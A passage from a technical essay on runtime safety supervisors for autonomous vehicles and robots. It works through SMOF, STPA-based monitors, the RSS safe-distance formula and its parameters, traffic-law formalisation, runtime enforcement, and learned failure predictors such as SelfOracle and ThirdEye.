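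The same model fits a shuttle whose door must stay closed above walking speed. Suppose walking speed is 6 km/h, the shuttle can accelerate at 1.5 m/s², and its brakes respond within 0.4 seconds. The shuttle can gain 0.6 m/s, or about 2.2 km/h, before the brakes respond, so the margin has to begin at about 3.8 km/h. If the supervisor can only brake, it must hold the shuttle below walking speed for the whole route, in case the door opens. If it can also lock the door, it locks the closed door at 3.8 km/h and lets the shuttle accelerate. If the door is still open at that speed, the supervisor brakes.

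The strategy's failure matters less for the factory robot than for the shuttle. Masson points out that the robot may never need to exceed the limit, even with its arm folded, so the engineers could accept the strategy that uses only the brakes. A shuttle that can't exceed walking speed is useless as transport. The formula applies equally to both cases, because it requires every non-catastrophic state to remain reachable, whether or not anyone needs it.

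### The airport robot

Masson applied the whole method to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the lamps along airport runways at night. The robot drives beside the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s and holds a light sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above them.

The analysis covered 1,623 deviations. Of these, 226 had a meaningful interpretation and 97 could cause harm, and together they led to ten hazards. Operating rules dealt with five, for example by requiring the control tower to confirm that the robot is going to a closed runway. The mechanical design dealt with another. The monitor had to handle the remaining four, and each became an invariant: the robot must not go too fast, move without working communication, enter a prohibited zone or collide with an obstacle.

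SMOF immediately found strategies for the speed and communication invariants, but not for the other two under its default requirements. For the prohibited zone, the only intervention was a full stop, which leaves the robot at the edge of the zone, unable to drive away. Masson switched to simple permissiveness, and SMOF then found the expected strategy, which in practice requires an operator to go out and move the robot.

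The collision invariant was much harder, because the robot has to work within centimetres of the lamps it must not hit. Its two laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a person, so the team added a third. But a rule that stopped the robot near every obstacle would still have halted it at the first lamp. After several rounds of discussion, the engineers designed a second intervention that prevents the robot from steering further towards the lamps. SMOF then found a strategy in a simplified model with one point-like obstacle and 16 warning states.

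A more realistic model, with five zones around the robot and several obstacles, had 94 warning states. Two interventions give four choices in each warning state (neither, either one, or both), so there were 4⁹⁴ possible strategies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The thorough search did not finish in a realistic time. A faster search that can miss solutions ended after four minutes without finding one. Masson then wrote the strategy by hand, using the result from the simplified model, and NuSMV confirmed that the strategy was safe and universally permissive.

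The automatic search therefore failed on the invariant closest to driving of the four, even though the robot moved only at walking pace. Checking still worked, because NuSMV had to examine only one strategy. The model for a road vehicle would be larger still, so engineers would probably have to propose the main rules themselves and use a model checker to check them, much as the KTH team did.

### When the search finds nothing

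Knowing only that no strategy exists is of little help to an engineer. Masson proposes three remedies, the first of which is a diagnosis. The program takes a strategy that is safe but not permissive, lists the states that the strategy makes unreachable, and identifies the interventions responsible. For the factory robot with only brakes, it reports that no path leads from braking in the margin to fast travel with the arm folded. For the airport robot with only brakes, it reports that the robot can never move while a lamp is under its sensor arm, and so can't do its job.

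Engineers can also adjust what permissiveness requires. Instead of demanding that every state stay reachable, they list the functions the machine needs and describe the states each one requires. The requirement becomes

AG EF req,

where req might be "the speed is within 1 km/h of cruising speed". At least one state that fits the description has to remain reachable. If the search still fails, the engineers can weaken the requirement for a particular function, and they know which function they have restricted.

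The last remedy is a method for suggesting new interventions. It starts with an imaginary intervention that removes only the steps into catastrophic states, then turns it into simpler ones that each act on a single variable. The engineer then discards or corrects any that can't be built. Masson built tools for the diagnosis and the adjustable requirements, but only worked through this third method on examples.

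One example was the factory robot's gripper, which carries open boxes that must not tilt too far. The method yielded four possible interventions, and the search found two strategies that used them. In one, the monitor stops the arm from rotating while it holds a box, and keeps the gripper from closing when it is already tilted. In the other, the monitor opens the gripper when a box it is holding begins to tilt, so the robot avoids holding a tilted box by dropping it.

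### Rules that conflict

The second gripper strategy satisfies its own invariant but violates another, that the robot must not drop a box. Such conflicts are to be expected because SMOF handles each invariant separately. In Masson's driving example, one rule makes a car brake when it is too close to the car in front, and another makes it speed up when the car behind is too close. If both cars are too close, it can't obey both rules.

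SMOF's answer is to combine the separate models into one and let NuSMV search it for clashes. If i and j are two interventions that must never occur together, the requirement is

AG ¬(i ∧ j),

where ∧ means "and". NuSMV easily detects blatant contradictions, such as raising and lowering the same quantity. The engineer has to list the less obvious ones. NuSMV also checks permissiveness again, because an intervention for one invariant may block states that the machine needs for another purpose. The four strategies for the airport robot passed.

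Somebody has to write the code that joins the models, which reintroduces the risk of mistakes. For example, the airport robot's speed has three classes in one invariant and two in another. In the thesis, the lines of code that link them use the first invariant's speed variable twice and never use the second's. As written, they would keep the combined speed in its lowest class, so NuSMV would miss any clash that occurs only at higher speeds. The code that Masson ran may be correct, and the permissiveness check would expose the mistake anyway, because the faster states would be unreachable.

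The check detects conflicts between rules but doesn't resolve them. Suppose a second rule unlocks the shuttle's door when a sensor detects smoke. Above walking speed, this conflicts with the rule that keeps the door locked, and no formula determines which should take priority. The engineers might decide that the shuttle should brake first and unlock the door once it is slow enough, but that is a new judgement about which danger is worse.

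### Monitoring the causes of unsafe actions

Another way to derive rules from hazards starts with STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed. The analyst models a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then looks for commands that could lead to harm. According to Guiochet, STPA focuses on chains of cause and consequence, whereas HAZOP-UML is meant only to find hazards.

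Gautham and colleagues used STPA to derive monitors for a simulated emergency braking system. The system warns the driver of an impending collision and, if the driver doesn't brake enough, applies the brakes in up to three stages. The analysis starts from losses, such as injury, and hazards that could lead to them, such as too small a gap to the object ahead. It then identifies unsafe control actions, such as failing to give a braking command when it is needed, giving one when it isn't, giving one at the wrong time or ending one too soon.

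For each unsafe action, the engineers describe scenarios that could cause it. For example, when the braking controller acts, it sends a status number to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle. If the throttle stays on, the car brakes and accelerates at the same time. The paper gives three possible causes and derives a condition to monitor from each.

| Cause | Monitored condition | Where the monitor sits |
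|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
| The status arrives late | The time between two messages stays below a limit | Vehicle network |
| The braking controller does not update the status | If deceleration exceeds a limit, the status is not zero | Braking controller |

In the first experiment, the researchers injected a fault into the status signal. The car braked with the throttle on, and after four seconds the gap had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The other two monitors detected nothing, because the speed controller responded correctly to the status it received and the network delivered its messages on time.

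In the second experiment, a simulated attacker injected sporadic messages into the vehicle's network, delaying the distance and speed data sent to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. A monitor on the braking logic raised an alarm later, when the time to collision had fallen below the stopping time and the car was not slowing down.

These results support placing monitors close to the possible causes, since a supervisor that checked only the gap would have had less time to act. They don't show how many real failures the monitors would catch, because the researchers injected faults that their own analysis had listed and that they had built the monitors to detect. The researchers also report no false-alarm rates, although the condition on deceleration could cause false alarms. If it measures how fast the car itself is slowing, a driver who brakes hard will trigger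 an alarm while the emergency system is rightly inactive.

The three conditions in the table are internal safety constraints, as defined earlier. The paper doesn't generate interventions or check permissiveness, which are SMOF's strengths. SMOF's monitor for the factory robot, however, doesn't depend on why the arm might extend. An engineering team could use STPA to decide what to monitor inside the nominal channel, and SMOF to decide what the supervisor should do when the vehicle nears a dangerous state.

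### How much depends on the analyst

Critics of hazard analysis object that two analysts may produce different rules. In two projects Guiochet describes, which used similar factory robots, one analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 768 of 1,694 deviations (45%), and another for 152 of 2,520 (6%). Yet the second project ended with more hazards, 28 against 21. Many deviations lead to the same hazard, so an analyst who dismisses one deviation will often find the same hazard under another guide word. The comparison is rough, since the robots and their tasks were not identical.

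The step from hazard to invariant leaves more room for judgement. At the airport, the original hazard was that the robot might block a runway on which an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The team considered letting the robot drive itself away, but would then have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and actuators. They decided that an operator should fetch it instead. The operator would need to know where it was, so the team adopted the rule that the robot must not move without working communication. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different rule. Masson says that no method exists for this step and that it relies on expertise.

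Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that engineers who write rules without it make the same judgements but don't record them. That is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't make the list of hazards complete. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard, and whether any list can be complete for public roads is also disputed.

HAZOP-UML's diagrams also don't show environmental conditions, an omission that matters more for cars than for factory robots. Guiochet notes that the same scenario may have different consequences in bright and in dim light. For example, a car's camera can miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers could examine every deviation under every relevant condition, but ten conditions would turn the airport robot's 1,623 deviations into more than 16,000.

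### What the coarse model leaves out

SMOF reduces speed to two or three classes and movement to steps between them, although braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The dynamics enter through the margin, which the engineer calculates from the real braking performance, and through the preconditions, such as the one on braking, which reflects the platform's inertia. NuSMV takes both as given, so its proof holds only if they are accurate. If the brakes need 0.8 seconds in the cold instead of 0.4, the shuttle will exceed walking speed with its door open under a strategy that NuSMV has proved safe.

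SMOF also assumes that an intervention works whenever its preconditions hold. Masson proposes relaxing this assumption by trying a less disruptive intervention first and keeping a guaranteed one in reserve. She and researchers at KTH worked on such an arrangement for a road vehicle with a safe-stop planner. One intervention slows the car to improve the planner's chances of finding a trajectory, and an emergency stop is kept in reserve.

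SMOF's standard template also fits traffic poorly. It lets a quantity move only to a neighbouring class in one step, so every approach to danger passes through a warning state. The gap to the car ahead, however, can skip that state, dropping from 40 metres to 8 at once when another driver cuts in. Engineers can avoid the jump by also modelling the cars in the next lane, as Masson did with the zones around the airport robot, but this adds warning states to a search that already failed with 94 of them.

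The margins also depend on how fast other things can move. An operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot works, so the fastest obstacle it can meet is a pedestrian at about 5 km/h. No such rule protects a car on a two-way road. At 25 m/s, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s² after half a second, the car needs 3.6 seconds and 52 metres to stop, and in that time an oncoming car at the same speed covers 91 metres. If the model allows the oncoming car to swerve across at any moment, the supervisor has to start braking whenever a vehicle comes within about 140 metres. The engineers have to assume that other drivers will usually stay in their lanes, because otherwise the car could not use the road.

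## Proving a few general rules of safe motion

An autonomous car can use a two-way road only if its engineers assume something about how other people drive. Researchers who look for general rules of safe motion start from these assumptions instead of a list of hazards. They assume limits on how hard other vehicles will brake, accelerate and swerve, then prove that a car that follows a few rules won't cause a collision as long as those limits hold.

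The best-known rules of this type are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

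### Why a few rules might be enough

Many different causes lead to the same few kinds of collision. A car needs the same gap whether the car ahead brakes for a dog, for a dropped ladder or because of a software fault. A rule about the gap therefore also covers causes that no analyst has thought of, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than the engineers assumed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a rule. A car that passes a list of test scenarios may still fail in similar ones, especially if its developers tuned it to pass. Road testing would take too long. In the United States, human drivers have a fatal accident about once per million hours, and the researchers assume that the public will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Checking this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and developers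 would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even then, a car that causes an average of one fatal accident per billion hours would have about a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

A simulator may predict accidents well for one version of the driving software but not model how people react to an odd manoeuvre by the next version. Engineers only have to prove a rule of safe motion once, because it applies to any planner. A monitor then only has to check whether the car obeys the rule.

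### Deriving the safe following distance

Two cars are driving in one lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rules assume. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and may accelerate during that time at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

During the response time the rear car covers at most v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. From that speed it needs a further (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) to stop. The front car needs v_f² / (2·b_max). The gap has to cover the difference, so the safe distance is

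d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)).

The maximum with zero only prevents a negative result when the front car is much faster.

The formula compares where the two cars stop, which is enough only if they are never closer together before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this condition holds when b_min is smaller than b_max. In that case, once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

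The requirement that b_min stay below b_max is easy to overlook. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the rear car brakes harder, with b_min at 8 m/s² and b_max at 6 m/s². With ρ at 0.5 seconds and a at 2 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 0.3 metres. But the rear car would hit the front car, because it closes 5 metres in the first 2.5 seconds, before its stronger braking starts to widen the gap. The paper suggests a larger b_min for automated cars, since they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. Engineers who do this must still keep b_min below b_max or use another formula.

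### What the parameters decide

Take both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², the safe distance is

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres.

If b_min is 6 m/s², the third term falls to 80.1 and the distance to about 39 metres. Other changes have large effects too.

| Response time ρ | Rear car brakes at b_min | Front car brakes at b_max | Safe distance |
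|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 63 m |

The proof holds for every row, so it gives no reason to prefer one. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,300 cars an hour if everyone kept a 79-metre gap, and about 2,450 if everyone kept a 39-metre gap. Drivers would also keep moving into the 79-metre gaps, and most of them would break the rule by doing so.

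The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². If worn tyres limit the rear car to 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², they collide with the rear car travelling at about 64 km/h. Critics of RSS object that real braking varies with tyres, load, slope and road surface.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters involve a trade-off. A larger b_max makes the assumption true of more cars but makes driving more defensive, and an infinite b_max would treat every car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) cites studies of RSS parameters on German highways and an extension to slopes and varying road conditions. It also proves that the RSS safety conditions are optimal, so nobody can shorten the distance without changing the assumptions. These replies answer the objection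 in principle, but the supervisor still has to determine which values apply to the road the car is on.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to include, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. It doesn't set values for them, so one developer could comply with a gap of 39 metres and another with 79.

### What the proof establishes

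In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car must then make the proper response. For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a, and after that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction from one safe moment to the next. The car sets off at a safe moment and can't hit the car ahead before the gap falls below d_min. Once the gap is that small, the formula guarantees that the proper response will either restore it, which gives a new safe moment, or stop the car without contact. A stopped car waits for a safe moment before setting off again. The same argument applies from each new safe moment, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

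The rear car will therefore not hit the front car, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. The automated car can still be in an accident, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if every road user made the proper response, but human drivers often won't.

The rules also assume that hardware and software work, and the proof treats positions and speeds as exact. Engineers who use RSS in a supervisor have to choose the assumed maximum acceleration, *a*, carefully, because a faulty nominal channel may accelerate as hard as the motor allows before the supervisor can act. For an electric car that can accelerate at 5 m/s², the 39-metre distance would grow to 47 metres.

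### Neighbouring lanes, junctions and pedestrians

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore defines a safe sideways distance similarly, with a small allowance because cars always drift a little in their lanes. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too small, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. If the cars were already in line and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake. If they were side by side and one moved toward the other, that car must stop its sideways movement.

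The risk estimate R̂ can't distinguish another driver's mistake from the nominal channel's. A monitor can if it records the order in which the distances become unsafe. In a careless merge the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and in a fast approach the front-to-back gap does.

RSS also avoids the conflict in Masson's example of a car caught between two others, because it never requires a car to speed up for a car behind it. Each nearby vehicle only adds an upper limit on acceleration, and the car must stay within the lowest one. The monitor can therefore check the other vehicles one at a time, while SMOF needed a joint model to find conflicts.

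At junctions, RSS gives one route priority, and a car on the other route must be able to stop before it enters. A driver with a green light still may not hit a car stuck in the junction. RSS uses separate parameters for pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, the paper assumes a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could then move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

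These extensions weaken the claim that RSS needs no list. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each rule applies to one driving scenario, such as following, cutting in or crossing, and both the rule and its proof depend heavily on the scenario. Defenders can answer that a list of traffic situations is much shorter than a list of hazards and changes less from one car model to the next. For places without lanes, such as car parks, RSS also has a general rule that compares all the paths two vehicles could take. The argument for RSS is therefore strongest when limited to the causes of hazards. Engineers don't have to predict why the car ahead brakes, though they still have to cover every arrangement of roads and vehicles.

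### RSS as a supervisor's rule

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits RSS into the Simplex architecture. When the RSS condition fails, the decision logic hands control to the simple controller, which then makes the proper response. Control returns to the complex controller once the condition holds with some margin, which prevents repeated switching between the two controllers.

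RSS is cautious, as the earlier example of a car at 25 m/s behind a van at 15 m/s shows. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s², the RSS distance is 55 metres. The rule based on R̂ triggered at 35 metres because it assumed that the van would hold its speed, whereas RSS allows for the van braking as hard as it can. A supervisor that braked at 55 metres would interrupt many ordinary approaches.

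The supervisor could instead wait to see whether the nominal channel makes the proper response, but ρ then has to cover both this wait and the supervisor's delay. At 30 m/s, an extra half second increases the safe distance from 39 to 60 metres.

### Checking every reachable position

Instead of using the formula, reachability analysis calculates everywhere another vehicle could be at each future moment, given its current position and speed and assumed limits on braking, acceleration and steering. It then checks whether the automated car's planned path enters any of these places at the same moment. If it doesn't, nothing the other driver does within those limits can cause a collision.

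The sets of possible positions grow quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch after one second, a 20-metre stretch after two and a 44-metre stretch after three, before the software adds the car's length or any sideways movement. Within a few seconds, the possible positions of a few such cars can fill a motorway.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues keep the sets manageable by leaving out behaviour for which the other driver alone would be responsible, such as swerving across the centre line. Reachability checking therefore depends on the same sort of assumption as RSS, but software can repeat the calculation for roads of many shapes, whereas RSS needs a definition and a proof for each arrangement.

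According to the 2018 paper, the guarantee from either method lasts one or two seconds. The car in the earlier oncoming-traffic example needed 3.6 seconds to stop, so a clear result for the next two seconds is not enough by itself. The planned path must also end in a safe stop, and the software must find another such path before the current one runs out.

### Translating traffic law

Traffic law already contains general rules of safe motion, so engineers could translate those instead of inventing their own. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is difficult because traffic law was written for people to interpret.

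The best-known attempt used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reports that Rizaldi and colleagues formalised three German overtaking rules in temporal logic, verified them in Isabelle and monitored an automated vehicle against one of them. One of the rules requires a driver who moves left to overtake not to endanger anyone following. A monitor can't measure "endangered", so the researchers had to define it precisely, a step they call concretisation. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that for the overtaking rule, the group used a definition of safe distance from German law that Rizaldi and Althoff had proved correct with a theorem prover.

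Whether a lane change is legal can depend on how endangerment is defined. Suppose a car moves into the left lane at 25 m/s, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 m/s. If the follower brakes gently, at 3 m/s² after one second, it closes about 27 metres of the gap and doesn't hit the car ahead, so on one reading the manoeuvre endangered no one. A stricter reading requires that the follower be able to stop even if the car ahead brakes fully. With braking of 6 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, that would take a gap of 98 metres, which makes the manoeuvre illegal. Isabelle can confirm that a formula follows from either definition but can't determine which one a court would accept.

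Other phrases can't be formalised with a distance alone. The British Highway Code tells drivers to make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. To check this, *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) develops a complete model of the manoeuvre and calculates how far away an oncoming vehicle must be. German law requires care towards pedestrians who are recognisably crossing, but doesn't define when a crossing becomes recognisable. Salem, Haber and colleagues suggest in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) that experts could use court rulings to interpret the phrase.

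Laws also have exceptions. Drivers may not cross a solid line, but Salem and colleagues describe a case in which developers might allow it because the lane is blocked and the next one is free. A court may decide only afterwards whether that was justified. Salem and colleagues propose recording each interpretation and its source, so that developers can revise the rule after a judgment or an accident. They accept that the resulting rules remain incomplete in open traffic.

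If a supervisor's rules were translated from law, they would start from obligations that a legislature has approved, which is a clear advantage over an engineer's private formula. But whoever translated the law would still set the precise thresholds. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules.

### Enforcing a distance rule on cruise control

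Recent work has moved from proving rules to applying them while a system runs. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) place a program called an enforcer between a cruise controller and the car. The enforcer can delay or block the controller's commands, or insert its own. They write the rule as a hybrid automaton, a model that has a few modes (such as accelerating, cruising and braking) and equations for how speed and distance change in each.

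In the example, the car must stay more than 10 metres behind another that travels at a constant 50 km/h. The car starts 95 metres behind at 10 m/s, and a faulty controller gives it too many commands to accelerate. Without the enforcer, the gap falls below 10 metres. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres. It inserts a command to cruise at 5.2 seconds, blocks another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at 10.7 seconds. With these changes, the gap stays above 10 metres. The enforcer takes 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to a command.

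The result shows that an enforcer can correct a bad controller quickly, even between the controller's one-second updates. But it comes from one modelled sequence of commands, in which the car ahead never brakes. If both cars were travelling at 50 km/h and the front one braked at 8 m/s², the RSS formula would require a gap of about 14 metres, even if the rear car braked at 6 m/s² after half a second. The enforcer could therefore satisfy its rule and still leave the car too close.

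The paper also gives a condition for enforcement to be possible. In every acceptable state, some action must lead to another acceptable state. As printed, the condition counts continuing with the previous command as an action that leaves the state unchanged, so every rule satisfies it. Even the state of a car 11 metres behind another and closing at 20 m/s meets the condition, although no brakes could keep the car more than 10 metres away. Sha's recovery region excludes such states. The method also works only for types of hybrid automata whose reachable states a computer can determine.

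### Sixty formulas on a real drive

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, tested a monitor for temporal logic with probabilities in a real automated vehicle. One of their example formulas is

P≥0.99 (□[0,10] d ≥ d_min),

which requires a probability of at least 99% that the distance d stays at or above d_min for the next ten seconds.

SENTIL first compares old sensor readings with the true values and fits a model of the errors. During the drive, it uses this model to generate many possible versions of the true signal from each reading, evaluates the formula on each version and counts how many satisfy it. Under the paper's bound, estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent samples. The bound covers only sampling error, so if the error model is wrong, taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

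The vehicle drove 87 kilometres in two hours on urban roads and highways. A Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, checked 60 formulas 85 times a second, including formulas for lane keeping, following distance and the probability of a collision. The slowest of the 612,000 rounds of checks took 11.09 milliseconds, within the deadline of 11.76 milliseconds.

The drive is good evidence that a car can have enough computing power to monitor dozens of formal rules. The paper's comparison with an older monitor, RTAMT, is less reliable. The paper states that RTAMT exceeded the deadline by a factor of 47, but the times it gives, 47 and 11.76 milliseconds, differ by a factor of four.

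SENTIL reported 23 violations. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level while the vehicle merged in dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah treat the violations as useful feedback, but they don't compare them with an independent record of what was dangerous, so the false-alarm rate and the number of missed failures are unknown. A supervisor that took over at each violation would have intervened about every five minutes, or every 3.8 kilometres. Engineers would have to decide which violations justify an intervention and which should only be logged, depending on the formula violated.

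### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that RSS aims to keep the car from causing accidents instead of avoiding accidents altogether. In one of the original paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS lets the car keep its normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. At 50 km/h, with the braking of 6 m/s² and half-second response used above, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car is not responsible under RSS, even though a slower approach might have saved the person's life.

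Defenders reply first that a car could not drive if it had to guard against everything. Anyone on the pavement might step out, and a supervisor that braked for all of them would stop the car on most city streets. They can also point to the fifth rule, which requires the car to make a legal evasive manoeuvre, if one exists, when another road user's failure to respond properly would otherwise cause an accident.

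This duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, and the car plans its manoeuvre on the assumption that the other road user will carry on as before. The manoeuvre must also respect the car's obligations to everyone else nearby. These limits are sensible, because swerving away from one collision can cause another, but they mean the fifth rule requires the car only to try to avoid a collision. Because a supervisor's job is to prevent harm, engineers could add a speed limit near people on the kerb, though this would make the rules less permissive.

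How much caution to require is partly a social choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, and treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Because the restatement leaves out the equations of motion, it can be used to work out what the obligations imply but not to calculate a safe distance in metres.

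Mobileye's supporters also argue that RSS would make human drivers safer. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to a system that brakes early on behalf of a human driver, and claims that accidents caused by driving decisions would become rare if everyone fully complied. The proof can't establish whether breaches of the RSS distance predict collisions in real, mixed traffic, which is an empirical question.

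### Closed and flooded roads

A car can keep every distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and still drive into floodwater or down a road that the police have closed. RSS covers decisions about other road users, and its formula has no term for water depth or a police officer's signal to stop.

Defenders can show that the rules cover some of these cases. A barrier across the road is an object with zero speed, so the formula gives a safe distance of 95 metres for a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s². A wet surface changes the braking parameters. For the rest, engineers could exclude flooded roads from the ODD and formalise the law on road closures. The supervisor then needs a rule for recognising each such condition, and someone has to think of the condition before writing the rule.

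## Learning to recognise failures from data

Researchers who train monitors from data try to avoid listing every dangerous condition in advance. They record the nominal channel as it drives and let a program learn which patterns precede failures.

In a research system, the nominal channel may be a steering network that takes a camera image of 44,800 pixels and returns one steering angle. Some images will lead it off the road, but a rule would have to describe those images in terms of gaps and speeds, which nobody can do. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes listing every hazardous condition in a written specification as challenging, if not infeasible.

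Wrong outputs are also hard to identify. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new stretch of road, and that a car usually leaves the road after a series of slightly inaccurate angles.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) argue in *EvoEye* that small errors across several modules can combine to cause a collision even when no single input or module looks abnormal. For example, perception may place a van slightly too far to the left, so the prediction module predicts that it will stay in its lane, and the planner leaves a gap that would be ample if it did.

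Stocco, Weiss and colleagues also argue that developers who know their network fails in fog will train it on images of fog, so the remaining failures are the ones nobody expected. This is slightly overstated, since developers know that a low sun blinds cameras and still can't fix the problem through training. But it explains why these researchers don't begin with a list of failures.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

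Stocco, Weiss and colleagues built a tool called SelfOracle around an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. An autoencoder that has seen only normal driving rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original values x and the rebuilt values x′:

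e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where N is the number of values in the image.

To set the alarm threshold, the tool fits a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the errors from normal driving. The engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(e) is the share of normal errors that are at most e. In the paper's example, the average error is about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. The tool averages the error over several images so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. Nobody has to supply an example of a failure.

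The researchers tested SelfOracle on three steering networks that they had trained in simulated sunshine, then added darkness, rain, snow and fog. With ε at 5%, the best version of SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the harmless three-second stretches in sunshine and in 11.9% of those in the changed conditions. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%, but in the results SelfOracle predicted only 56% with ε at 1%.

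Some alarms came six seconds before the failure. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues advise caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually, providing early signs that may be absent before real failures.

### Looking at what the network attends to

A monitor that sees only camera images can't tell that the steering network itself is badly trained. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues therefore looked inside the network. Their tool, ThirdEye, computes an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle:

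h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image and f is the steering network. The tool averages the maps from 20 slightly noisy copies of each image. In normal driving, the attention gathers on the edges of the lane. Before a failure, part of it may drift to the background. One version of ThirdEye scores how much the map changes from frame to frame, and another scores how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the map. Both then set a threshold much as SelfOracle does.

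The test contained 349 failures. About two-thirds came from networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels, and then tested in ordinary sunshine. Because the images were familiar, SelfOracle had little to detect. It caught 54% of these failures three seconds in advance, while the frame-to-frame version of ThirdEye caught all of them.

Over the whole test, ThirdEye detected 99% of failures (its recall), and 44% of its alarms were correct (its precision). SelfOracle had a recall of 86% and a precision of 31%. Most of the alarms from both tools were therefore false.

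Other researchers have tried related signals. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that estimates the steering error directly, and does so better from attention maps than from camera images. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares SelfOracle and ThirdEye with measures of the steering network's uncertainty.

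### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

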